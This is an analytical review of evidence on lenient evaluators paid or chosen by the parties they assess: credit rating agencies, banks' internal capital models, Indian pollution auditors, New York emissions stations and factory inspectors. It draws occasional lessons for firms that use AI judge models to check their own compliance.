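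Several checks support the explanation that agencies were protecting their clients. The effect was stronger when an agency's own rating determined the interest rate, and when the client was a junk-rated company, which brings in more fees. It persisted when Herpfer and Maturana followed the same loan over time, and after a fall in commodity prices that the affected companies could hardly have hidden. It did not appear in loans whose rate depended on accounting ratios instead of ratings. The remaining weakness is that borrowers and lenders negotiate the table of rates, and may put the largest increases where they think, for reasons the data don't capture, that a downgrade is unlikely.

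Herpfer and Maturana also report that the effect didn't weaken after the agencies settled with the US Justice Department. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the data end in 2016, less than two years after S&P settled and before Moody's did. Their finding that agencies behaved much the same from 2001 to 2016 is more informative, since that period includes the crisis and the years of investigations that followed.

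An older study found the opposite. If an agency delays a downgrade to help a client, investors have more time to notice the trouble, so the bond's price should fall well before the downgrade. Covitz and Harrison (2003) looked for this pattern in about 2,000 rating changes between 1997 and 2002, as Bae, Driss and Roberts (2017) recount in *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?*. Prices moved less in advance for large issuers and for companies about to fall to junk, the cases where an agency has most reason to delay. But a sample of rating changes can't include downgrades that an agency never made, which Herpfer and Maturana's method can detect. The result could also arise because agencies watch their largest clients more closely.

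### Competitors, and agencies that investors pay

Fitch's growth gave researchers a way to test whether a third large agency would improve ratings. According to Herpfer and Maturana, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that the quality of S&P's and Moody's corporate bond ratings fell as Fitch's market share rose in different industries. A weakness of the study is that Fitch didn't gain market share at random and may have grown fastest in industries where credit risk was changing anyway. In their review, Bae and colleagues conclude that studies of corporate bonds have conflicting results, but that competition is strongly associated with inflated ratings of structured products such as CDOs.

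Research on CDOs shows more of how competition between rating agencies works. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), Griffin, Nickerson and Tang compared the assumptions S&P and Moody's made about the same deals. The agencies often disagreed about the quality of the assets and the chance that many would default together, yet their AAA tranches were typically the same size. An agency was more likely to adjust its result upwards when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

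AAA tranches rated by two agencies defaulted more often than those rated by one, which points to catering rather than rating shopping. If honest agencies made independent mistakes and issuers published only the best results, tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer. The second rating didn't provide an independent check because each agency had been willing to move towards the other. A firm that runs two judge models could have the same problem if it tunes the stricter one until they agree.

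Competition can help if someone other than the issuer pays the new agency. A few agencies, such as Egan-Jones, have traditionally sold their ratings to investors. Herpfer and Maturana report that Xia (2014) found these ratings can discipline the issuer-paid agencies. Outsiders can compare an investor-paid rating with the issuer-paid one, which raises the chance that an inaccurate rating will be exposed.

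It is less clear that investor-paid ratings are better in themselves. Efing and Hau cite a comparison in which Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers, was more accurate and timely than Moody's. But Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones's corporate ratings with those of three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither payment model was consistently stricter or more accurate. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient, with similar or lower accuracy. With so few investor-paid agencies to study, it is hard to separate the effect of the payment model from the quality of a particular agency.

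### Private ratings of insurers' assets

The largest recent dispute concerns private letter ratings, which an agency gives only to an issuer and selected investors. US life insurers use them for loans and bonds that have no public rating. Like a public rating, a private one legally determines how much capital the insurer must hold, so a better grade lets the insurer do more business with the same capital. Insurers held about 2,850 privately rated securities in 2019 and 8,152 in 2023. Smaller agencies such as Egan-Jones and Kroll (KBRA) issue most of these private ratings.

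The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state regulators, has an office that can assess such securities itself. In 2024 the NAIC published a comparison of private ratings with the office's own assessments, based on 2023 data. The private ratings were on average 2.74 notches more favourable, with a gap of 3 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. The comparison did not use public ratings of the same securities as its benchmark. The details come from Financial Times articles that Scope Ratings (2026), itself a rating agency, submitted to the EU's financial markets regulator.

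The NAIC also looked at 109 securities that moved from one of its own assessments to a private rating during 2023. The new rating was higher for 80% of them and lower for 4%. In eight cases it was at least six notches higher, and all eight ratings came from small agencies. These securities aren't a fair sample, because an insurer that considers the NAIC's assessment too harsh has a good reason to pay for a private rating. The comparison also can't show which side was right, because only later defaults can reveal that.

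KBRA called the NAIC's study "statistically unsound" after Fitch, a competitor, cited it in a report critical of smaller agencies. In May 2025 the NAIC removed the study from its website for "further editorial work to clarify the analysis presented". The withdrawal doesn't show that the figures were wrong, but they no longer have their publisher's support. Egan-Jones replied to similar criticism that its public ratings of 1,170 companies differed from a major agency's by only 0.19 notches on average. That is weak evidence about its private ratings, which outsiders can't check.

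*Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, May 2026) uses a better benchmark, comparing privately and publicly rated bonds from the same issuer at the same time. It covers bonds held by 772 US life insurers from the end of 2020 to the end of 2024. Each bond carries a risk charge, the percentage of its value that counts towards the insurer's required capital. The charge was about 1.9 percentage points lower for privately rated bonds, roughly the difference between BBB and BB+. That is two notches, not far from the NAIC's withdrawn estimate. For investment-grade bonds alone, the gap was closer to 1 point.

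Two bonds from one issuer can still carry different risks. For example, privately rated bonds are more likely to be backed by collateral, which can justify a better rating. Controlling for collateral and other contract terms hardly changed the estimate. Insurers also earned about the same yield on an issuer's privately and publicly rated bonds, which suggests that they didn't consider the private ones much safer, though the yield estimate is imprecise. The study shows that private ratings are more generous than public ones, but without data on defaults it can't prove that they are wrong.

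Gschossmann and colleagues then ask whether a change in US rules increased demand for private ratings. Until 2021, the rules imposed a 0.39% charge on every bond rated from AAA to A−. The new rules set a separate charge for each notch, from 0.16% for AAA to 1.02% for A−. They were meant to stop insurers from buying the riskiest bonds within each broad category, but they also made a favourable rating more valuable.

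Insurers whose existing bonds faced larger increases bought more privately rated ones. An insurer with one standard deviation more exposure to the reform raised the privately rated share of its bonds by 0.77 percentage points, about half the average share before the reform. The effect was strongest among insurers with little capital to spare. It did not extend to privately sold bonds with public ratings, which suggests that insurers wanted the private ratings themselves and not just the higher returns on assets that are hard to sell. Across the industry, the privately rated share of bonds rose from 5% to 10.4%, though the reform accounts for only part of that growth.

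### Who sees through inflated ratings

Some professional buyers allow for inflated ratings. Before the crisis, investors demanded higher yields on mortgage-backed securities from the largest issuers, according to work by He, Qian and Strahan cited by Efing and Hau. In *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, Badoer, Demiroglu and James find that corporate bond investors charge more when an issuer-paid rating is higher than an investor-paid one. (James had worked as a paid expert for S&P in litigation over structured products.) An inflated rating therefore saves the issuer less than it appears to if buyers have another opinion to compare it with.

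The banks that made the loans in Herpfer and Maturana's study also charged for the conflict. Interest margins were about 6% higher when a downgrade would be expensive, which gave agencies more reason to hesitate before downgrading. But much of this premium disappeared from the loans' market price within a year, as mutual funds and other investors traded them. The banks were also more likely to sell these loans, and sold them sooner. As the best-informed buyers, the banks thus protected themselves and passed some of the risk to others. CDO investors fared worse because they paid extra for tranches with two AAA ratings, which later defaulted more often.

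The size of the inflation varies much as economic models predict. For ordinary corporate bonds, the estimates are small, and some researchers find no inflation at all. The estimate for the 1970s is a fifth of a rating category, whereas Griffin and Tang calculated a drop from AAA to BBB for CDOs. The large estimates come from complex securities in a boom, or from ratings that few people can see and that reduce a buyer's capital requirement. Because these studies use different measures and benchmarks, they show a clear difference in inflation but not its exact size.

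The evidence gives the least support to the prediction that ratings inflation requires buyers who trust the ratings. Life insurers employ credit analysts and had reason to know what they were buying. Privately rated bonds paid them about 95 basis points more than publicly rated bonds with the same grade, roughly the usual gap between BBB and BB bonds. The insurers earned the return on a riskier bond while holding capital for a safer one. Having investors pay for ratings doesn't solve this problem, because an insurer can want a high rating as much as any issuer does. Egan-Jones, however, says that investors are the main payers for its ratings, "thereby assuring independence".

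The regulator and policyholders bear the risk instead. Based on reported ratings, the insurers most exposed to the 2021 reform made their bond portfolios safer, cutting their average risk charge by 11.5 basis points between 2020 and 2024. After Gschossmann and colleagues corrected for inflated private ratings, the reduction was only about 6 basis points.

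## Banks that use their own risk models to meet capital rules

Under international rules introduced in 2007, a large bank with its supervisor's permission estimates the risk of its own loans, and those estimates determine how much capital it must hold. This is the closest case in finance to a firm running the model that judges its compliance, because the bank builds the model, chooses the data and gains from a lenient result. An insurer that wants to hold less capital against a bond has to find an agency that will rate the bond favourably, whereas the bank can produce a favourable estimate itself. Economists can later check the bank's estimates against actual defaults.

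### What a lower estimate is worth

A bank's capital is its shareholders' money, including the profits it has kept, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Banks generally consider capital more expensive than borrowed money, so they want to hold less of it. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets the international minimum. Its first accord, in 1988, gave each broad class of assets a fixed risk weight and required banks to hold capital worth 8% of their weighted assets. A company loan had a weight of 100%, whether the company was financially sound or close to failure.

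The second accord, Basel II, let approved banks replace the fixed weight with one that depends on the borrower's probability of default within a year. The bank estimates that probability and enters it in the Committee's formula. Under an "advanced" version, it also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. Other banks kept the fixed weights, now called the standardised approach.

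Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, work out what the formula requires for a typical German company loan. For an unsecured loan of €10 million, the fixed weight requires €800,000 of capital. If the bank puts the probability of default at 0.38%, the median in their data, the weight falls to 65% and the requirement to €519,000. If the right figure is 0.54%, the bank should hold €609,000, so the low estimate reduces its required capital by €90,000.

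Such an estimate is hard to refute. A bank with 1,000 of these loans should expect about four defaults a year if the lower figure is right and about five if the higher one is, and chance could easily produce either number. The capital formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so lowering the estimate by a given amount reduces a bank's required capital most on loans that already look safe.

### Estimates and defaults at German banks

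Germany introduced the system in stages, which gave Behn and colleagues a comparison group. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 applied to use their own models, and supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time. While a portfolio was awaiting approval, the bank already reported its risk estimates for those loans, but the estimates did not affect how much capital it had to hold. The data cover loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012.

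| | Estimate determines capital | Estimate does not yet determine capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The estimates that determined capital were too low in all five years. The two groups of borrowers may have differed, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once. For the same company in the same year, a bank whose estimate determined its capital reported a probability of default 22% to 29% lower than a bank whose estimate did not.

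The gap between predicted and actual defaults was widest for the loans that looked safest, which is also where it saved banks the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% would default, and 0.53% did. In the quarter with the highest estimates, defaults were only 1.2 times the prediction. If the capital formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of their loans, 76% more than the rules required. About €24 billion of that was for the loans that looked safest.

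When a portfolio moved to the new system, banks hardly changed their estimates for existing borrowers, where a supervisor would have noticed a cut. But in 2009, they underestimated defaults on new loans from the first year of the reform by 0.8 percentage points more than on loans from the year before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that an approved model can stay the same while its inputs become more optimistic, because some inputs, such as the quality of a company's management, are matters of opinion.

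The models used to set capital requirements were better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. But a model can rank borrowers well and still underestimate every borrower's probability of default, just as a judge model can rank messages correctly by suspicion and still apply a lenient threshold.

Honest errors could explain some of this. Suppose several banks misjudge a company's risk in different ways. The most optimistic bank offers the best terms, wins the loan and reports its estimate, so estimates for new loans come out too low even if no bank has deliberately lowered its own. A seller who shops among honest raters gets inflated ratings in the same way. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew the real risk. This evidence is weaker, because the interest rates had to be inferred from repayment records,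 which was possible for only a small share of the loans. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud.

### Banks short of capital report less risk

If banks understate risk to save capital, the banks with the least capital to spare should understate it the most. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) tested this on large US loans that several banks had made jointly. It used the risk estimates that fifteen banks reported to supervisors between 2010 and 2013, and compared each estimate with the median for the same loan. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it.

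Banks with capital ratios one percentage point lower reported default probabilities 0.07 percentage points lower, on loans with a median estimate of 0.70%. The link also held within the same bank over time, so lasting differences in banks' appetite for risk cannot explain it. It was stronger for loans that made up a large part of the bank's portfolio and for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the interest they charged, which suggests that the people setting rates used information the reported estimates left out.

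The study does not compare the estimates with defaults, so it measures disagreement rather than error. Some of the banks were still in a trial period in which the estimates did not affect their capital, though they could expect that to change.

Trading losses offer a faster check. Banks forecast their "value at risk", usually a loss that their trading portfolio should exceed on only one day in 100. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses these forecasts from 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. Losses beyond the forecast are called "exceptions", and an accurate model should produce about 0.63 of them per quarter. The banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period but 1.52 between 2007 and 2009.

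When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter. Greater risk-taking can't explain this, because a bank that takes more risk should also forecast larger losses. The financial crisis is a more serious alternative explanation, since it may have reduced the capital of the banks with the worst models. Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter, which removes the effect of shocks common to all of them but not of differences in how well each had prepared.

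Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, studied 115 banks in 21 countries that won approval for their own models. After approval, the average risk weight fell from 51.5% to 48.6%. For a typical bank, that raised the capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital. The drop alone is little proof of manipulation, because the Basel Committee had intended some reduction, and better measurement or a move to safer loans would also lower the weights. When Mariathasan and Merrouche controlled for types of loan, only 148 observations remained, and the average effect was no longer statistically significant in their fullest test.

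But weakly capitalised banks cut their risk weights more than others, even with those controls. Risk weights also fell more in countries with weaker external audit, and where a supervisor had many model-using banks to watch. Among the banks in the sample that later failed or needed a rescue, those that had not yet switched to their own models reported rising risk beforehand, as one would expect. The banks that had switched reported no such rise, and the weakly capitalised ones among them reported falling risk.

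### How much of the difference is honest

Banks also disagree for reasons unrelated to capital. *An analysis of the consistency of banks' internal ratings* (Berg and Koziol, 2017) compared 40 banks' estimates for 17,000 German companies over the same years that Behn and colleagues studied. Estimates for the same company varied widely, but consistent differences between strict and lenient banks explained only 5% of the variation. That looks more like honest errors that differ from model to model than like a few banks deliberately skewing all their estimates.

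Bank-wide leniency can still matter even if it explains only 5% of the variance in banks' estimates. Suppose that estimates for a company typically differ by 50% of its true probability of default. The leniency would then typically shift a bank's estimates by about 11% of the true probability. Across 1,000 loans, independent errors about individual companies mostly cancel, leaving an average error of about 1.5%, while the 11% remains. Capital depends on the total, so a small error in the same direction on every loan distorts it more than larger independent errors do.

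Real differences in what banks own explain much of the variation in their capital charges. The European Banking Authority, which helps write the EU's banking rules, found in its *Summary report on the comparability and pro-cyclicality of capital requirements* (2013) that four observable factors, including the mix of loans and the share already in default, explain about half the difference between banks' capital charges. The consultancy Europe Economics, in a report for a banking lobby, cites a Basel Committee estimate that 75% of the variation in credit risk weights reflects real differences in risk. Both figures cover only differences between banks, so neither would reveal leniency that all banks shared. Behn and colleagues could detect such leniency because they had data on actual defaults.

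### Approval of models and of changes

Supervisors had approved every model used to set capital in the German study. A bank first had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model measured risk properly. It then had to check the model against actual defaults every year. It could not move single loans in or out of an approved portfolio, so it could not choose whichever approach required less capital for each loan. Loan officers could override the model's estimate, but if they did this too often, the supervisor could ask for a new model.

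These rules blocked the crudest tricks, but the banks still underestimated defaults. Many had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. Supervisors examined the models one at a time, often with too little data to prove a bias, and did not see the interest rates. In 2017 the European Central Bank, which had taken over supervising many of these banks, began a special review with more than 200 on-site inspections. Ordinary approval had evidently missed a lot, because by the time the review ended in 2021 it had added about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets (the total of their loans and other assets, each multiplied by its weight).

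In 2026, banks in the EU, the UK and the US still need approval to start using their own models for capital purposes. EU and UK banks also need permission before they make a material change to a model, and must notify their supervisor of smaller changes. US banks must report significant changes.

### Back-tests with a penalty

For trading models, supervisors have a remedy that does not require proof of bad faith. They count the exceptions over the past 250 trading days and multiply the bank's reported risk by a number that rises with the count.

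| Zone | Exceptions in 250 trading days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3.0 |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.4 to 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.0 |

In the yellow zone, the bank has to show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the supervisor presumes the model is unsound and can make the bank use a harsher standard model.

Even with a result every day, the test is fairly weak. An accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions in 250 days, but it has an 11% chance of landing in the yellow zone with at least five. A model that produces exceptions at twice the proper rate has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone.

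The penalty can also come too late. Begley and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that a bank whose equity is one standard deviation lower than an honest bank's under-reports its risk by about 20%. If daily results follow a bell curve, such a bank should expect about eight exceptions a year, which would raise its multiplier to 3.75. Since 3.75 × 0.8 = 3, the penalty cancels the saving. But the bank gets the saving at once, and the multiplier rises only after the exceptions have accumulated, so a bank desperate for capital may accept the later penalty.

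Banks seem to respond to the zones. Begley and colleagues sorted banks by their exceptions over the previous three quarters. Those on course to stay green averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, against 2.38 for those on course for yellow. They argue that a bank in the green zone reports cautiously to stay there, while one already heading for yellow has less to lose. A persistently bad model would produce a similar pattern. The gap remained when the researchers compared only banks near the boundary, but just 24 of the 445 observations were in the yellow group.

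Colliard (2015) supports such penalties on theoretical grounds. In his model, penalising banks that report low risk and then suffer abnormal losses is a powerful remedy, though the penalties need adjusting when the uncertainty is about rare, extreme losses. Plosser and Santos point out that loan models carry no set penalty for poor performance. The penalty scale for trading models dates from 1996 and is still in use in the EU, UK and US in late 2026. The EU and UK have postponed its successor until at least 2027.

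### Comparing banks on the same borrowers

In benchmarking, supervisors ask several banks to assess the same real or invented borrowers and look for outliers, without having to wait for any borrower to default. Mariathasan and Merrouche recount that UK supervisors had tried this by 2010 and found a wide range of capital requirements for one common portfolio. EU supervisors run such exercises regularly, and US supervisors can compare banks' estimates in the register of shared loans that Plosser and Santos used.

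An outlier isn't necessarily wrong, since the bank may operate in a different market or choose borrowers differently. The EBA therefore treats a large divergence as a reason to examine the bank's methods. Evidence that benchmarking improves estimates is only indirect. Behn and colleagues found weaker results for the few German companies with a public credit rating, and Plosser and Santos found less shading for public companies. This suggests that banks may be more careful when a supervisor has something to compare their estimates with.

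Benchmarking cannot reveal leniency that every bank shares, and it might encourage such leniency. Plosser and Santos warn that banks may start to report what they expect other banks to report.

### A floor under the models

The output floor, which the Basel Committee added to the Basel III accord in 2017, limits how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. The bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own estimates and once with standardised weights. The total it uses for its capital requirement cannot be lower than 72.5% of the standardised total.

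For a bank whose loans all have a standardised weight of 100%, the floor sets minimum capital at 0.725 × 8%, or 5.8% of its lending. In the German data, the loans that looked safest required capital of 1.9% based on the banks' estimates and 6.1% based on actual defaults. The floor would close most of that gap for a bank that made only such loans. But the floor applies to a bank's total requirement, so a bank with many risky loans can keep its low estimates for the loans that look safe as long as the total doesn't fall below the floor.

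The floor also raises the requirement for a bank whose loans are safe. Once it binds, the bank saves no capital by understating risk further, but it also gets no reward for improving its estimates. PGGM (2024), a Dutch pension investor that shares loan risk with banks, objects that limits on internal models could weaken banks' modelling and leave investors with less data. Colliard considers ratios that ignore risk counter-productive because he thinks the problem is that banks hide what they know about risk, not that nobody can model it. His criticism covers the leverage ratio, which gives every asset the same weight, but applies less strongly to the output floor, because standardised weights do vary with risk, if crudely. Behn and colleagues favour limits on banks' discretion and doubt that models supplied by supervisors would work much better, since banks would adapt to those too.

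The EU is raising the floor in steps between 2025 and 2030, according to Risk Insights, an online guide to the rules. The floor is 55% in 2026. The UK has set 1 January 2027 as its start date and plans to reach the full level in 2030. In the United States, a 2010 law stops large banks from using their models to go below the standardised requirement, which amounts to a floor of 100%. PGGM reports that US regulators later proposed abolishing internal models for capital purposes. The regulators issued a new package of proposed capital rules on 19 March 2026, according to Columbia Law School's blog on corporate law.

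### Defaults and violations

Back-testing works for banks because defaults come to light. Loan contracts usually treat a company's default on one loan as a default on all of them, so every lender to the company finds out. Many compliance violations are never discovered. The consumer lender in the earlier example cleared 16 misleading messages a month at its strict threshold and 56 at its lenient one. It would receive five or six complaints a month at the lenient threshold if 10% of misleading messages drew complaints, and as many at the strict threshold if 35% did. The lender could find out which rate is right only by rereading cleared messages.

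A default is also easier to define than a violation. A borrower who is more than 90 days late has normally defaulted, whatever the bank's model predicted. Banks still have some leeway. After a review by the European Central Bank in 2013, 25 German banks had to set aside about €3 billion more for losses on company loans. Whether an advert is "misleading" is much more open to interpretation, and competent reviewers can disagree about the same one. A firm whose judge model fails a back-test can therefore dispute whether the messages were violations. If its own staff decide that question, both the model and the standard for testing it can become more lenient.

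## Experiments and field data on auditors paid by the audited

A pollution reading is easier to check than a verdict on an advert because a second team can measure the same chimney again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, used such repeat measurements in a randomised trial in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Working with the state's regulator, they stopped some plants from choosing and paying their own auditors, then looked at how the auditors' reports changed. The researchers created this comparison themselves, whereas studies of credit ratings rely on past events such as S&P's switch in 1974.

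### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting plants have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the ordinary system, each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited in three seasons to measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, then sent its report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, the safeguards were strict. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for false reports.

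Judging by audit prices, this seems to have achieved little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that some reports sold for as little as 10,000. At such prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

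The trial covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked about half of the plants at random and assigned each an auditor, also at random. A central fund paid these auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the readings by visiting unannounced and measuring the same pollutants in the same place, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

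The other plants carried on as before. Near the end of the second year, the researchers back-checked a sample of these plants too, without warning their auditors. The percentages below are based on the researchers' estimates for all pollutants combined.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the legal limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the legal limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
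| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported about a third as many violations as the back-checks found. For airborne dust, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. The back-checks put only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, presumably because inventing a figure just under the limit took less work than measuring. So auditors filed false reports to save effort as well as to please clients.

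The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one, so better auditors moving to the reformed plants can't explain the result. Roughly 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit, but adjusting for this hardly changed the estimates of false compliance. Some false reporting continued under the reform. Auditors at the reformed plants still put 39% of dust readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

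About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. J-PAL, the research network to which the team belongs, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was small enough that it could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group also increase the average difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it.

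The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because only they were likely to face a serious penalty once reports became more accurate. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

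### Four changes at once

Duflo and colleagues cannot tell which part of the reform produced the results, because each reformed plant got every part at once. Their 473 plants were too few to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. If auditors are back-checked but not randomly assigned, plants can still look for one with a reputation for leniency. If they are randomly assigned but the fee isn't fixed, the plant can bargain the price down until the auditor can't afford to measure anything.

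When pay for accuracy started in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its previous trend. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but every reformed plant's auditor became eligible at once, so something else that changed that winter could have contributed. There is weaker evidence for back-checks. Audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately at ordinary plants, where they had not expected anyone to check. The trial does not separate the effect of random assignment from that of the central fund, so it does not show whether either would work alone.

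Gujarat adopted most of the package. 3ie, which funded the study, reports that the regulator approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed fee, but it gives no figures for the accuracy of audits since then. Such figures matter because Duflo and colleagues measured only two years and warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but call these estimates far from definitive.

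In the debate about AI, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) cites the trial and suggests appointing auditors from a pool. Of the trial's four changes, back-checks are the easiest to apply to judge models. If independent reviewers reread a random 20% of the messages that the consumer lender's model clears each month, they would expect to find about 3 misleading ones under the strict threshold and about 11 under the lenient one. Reviewers will disagree about borderline adverts more than engineers disagree about dust measurements, so the comparison would be less clear than in Gujarat, but a difference that large should be detectable within a few months.

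Random assignment is harder to copy with judge models. A software vendor can tune a separate version of its model for every firm, which Gujarat's auditors could not do with their measuring instruments. Randomly assigning vendors would therefore achieve little unless somebody also controlled which version each firm used. A firm that runs its own judge model has no outside auditor to reassign. Gujarat's auditors also went into the plants and took the samples themselves, while a judge model usually receives only what the firm sends it.

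### Car owners and testing stations

The trial did not vary how hard auditors had to compete for clients, but car emissions tests provide some evidence on that. In New York State, licensed private businesses such as garages and dealers carry out the tests, and each car owner chooses where to go. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010.

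The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so a station can't attract customers by charging less. Stations can make much more from servicing and repairs. These cost an estimated $2,200 a year for a 2006 Jeep, and about half of that is typically gross profit. Passing a doubtful car keeps it on the road and preserves the owner's goodwill toward the station.

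A 2002 study by Hubbard, cited by Bennett and colleagues, found that Californian motorists were more likely to return to a station that had passed their car. In New York, failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to come back the following year. Some of these owners may have been annoyed or thought the failure was a mistake, so the figures don't prove that they went looking for an illegal pass, but the station loses their business either way.

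Bennett and colleagues compared cars of the same model, age and mileage. Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. This small increase amounts to a little over 1% of failures, because only 7% of cars fail. They estimate that competition produced at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

Stations don't open at random, and Bennett and colleagues accept that they cannot prove causation, but their supporting checks are good. Having more nearby stations did not raise pass rates at stations that serve only an organisation's own fleet, which have no customers to lose, or for luxury cars, whose owners switch stations less often. New stations responded to nearby competitors much more strongly than established ones did, and 40% of new stations closed within a year.

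The most useful comparison is between cars whose tests are easier and harder to cheat. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but some of the computer's self-checks then show as incomplete until the car has covered enough miles. The rules allow two incomplete checks on cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so the trick is easier with older cars. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer cars. Competition seems to have produced leniency only where the rules made cheating easier. By the same reasoning, who pays for a judge model should matter less if neither the vendor nor the client can alter the threshold.

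Like a judge model, the people who carry out these tests gain almost nothing personally from a pass. Stations pay them by the hour, and undercover investigations have found few bribes to individual inspectors. Yet earlier research cited by Bennett and colleagues found that when inspectors change employers, their pass rates move towards those of the new station. The inspectors apply a standard that the business sets. A judge model doesn't benefit from keeping a client, but that offers little protection if the vendor that tunes it does.

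Fleet stations are the nearest equivalent to a firm that runs its own judge model. With no competitors nearby, they passed comparable cars about 4 percentage points less often than public stations did. Many belong to city governments, universities and utilities, which may work their vehicles harder and can easily repair and retest them. A lender that blocks its own advert loses sales, so it has more to gain from a false pass than these fleet owners do. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that anyone who tests their own compliance will cheat.

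Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found a sharp break in the distribution of emissions results at the legal limit. When the state tightened the limit, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately, and it is unlikely that so many engines became cleaner that quickly. As in Gujarat, the pattern of results can point to manipulation before anyone repeats a measurement. A regulator could look for a similar cluster just inside the pass mark in a judge model's scores, provided the firm has to keep the scores and not just the verdicts. Such a cluster would be a reason to investigate but not proof of manipulation, because an honest firm could also produce one by rewriting adverts until they pass.

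### Factory inspections

Whoever pays an inspector usually also chooses the inspector, but these roles are partly separate in inspections of factories in global supply chains. Many large brands hire inspection companies to check whether their suppliers comply with a code of conduct on issues such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. The brand usually decides which factories to inspect and whether it or the factory pays. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 inspections of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009, all by one inspection company. It compared inspections of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories do not affect the comparison.

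An average inspection found 6.5 violations.

| Feature of the inspection | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| An inspector on the team has inspected the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained inspector has taken seven more courses | About 1 more |
| An inspector on the team has a graduate degree | No clear difference |
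| The visit is unannounced | No clear difference |

The payment effect is about 8%. In interviews, the researchers found no sign that brands made better or worse factories pay, but the payer wasn't assigned at random. Without back-checks, the study also can't show how many violations both kinds of inspection missed, or whether a longer list of violations was always more accurate. With those limits, the small effect fits the view that payment does less damage when the client doesn't also choose the inspector. Gujarat's plants chose and paid their auditors, who missed most violations, but the two settings differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the question.

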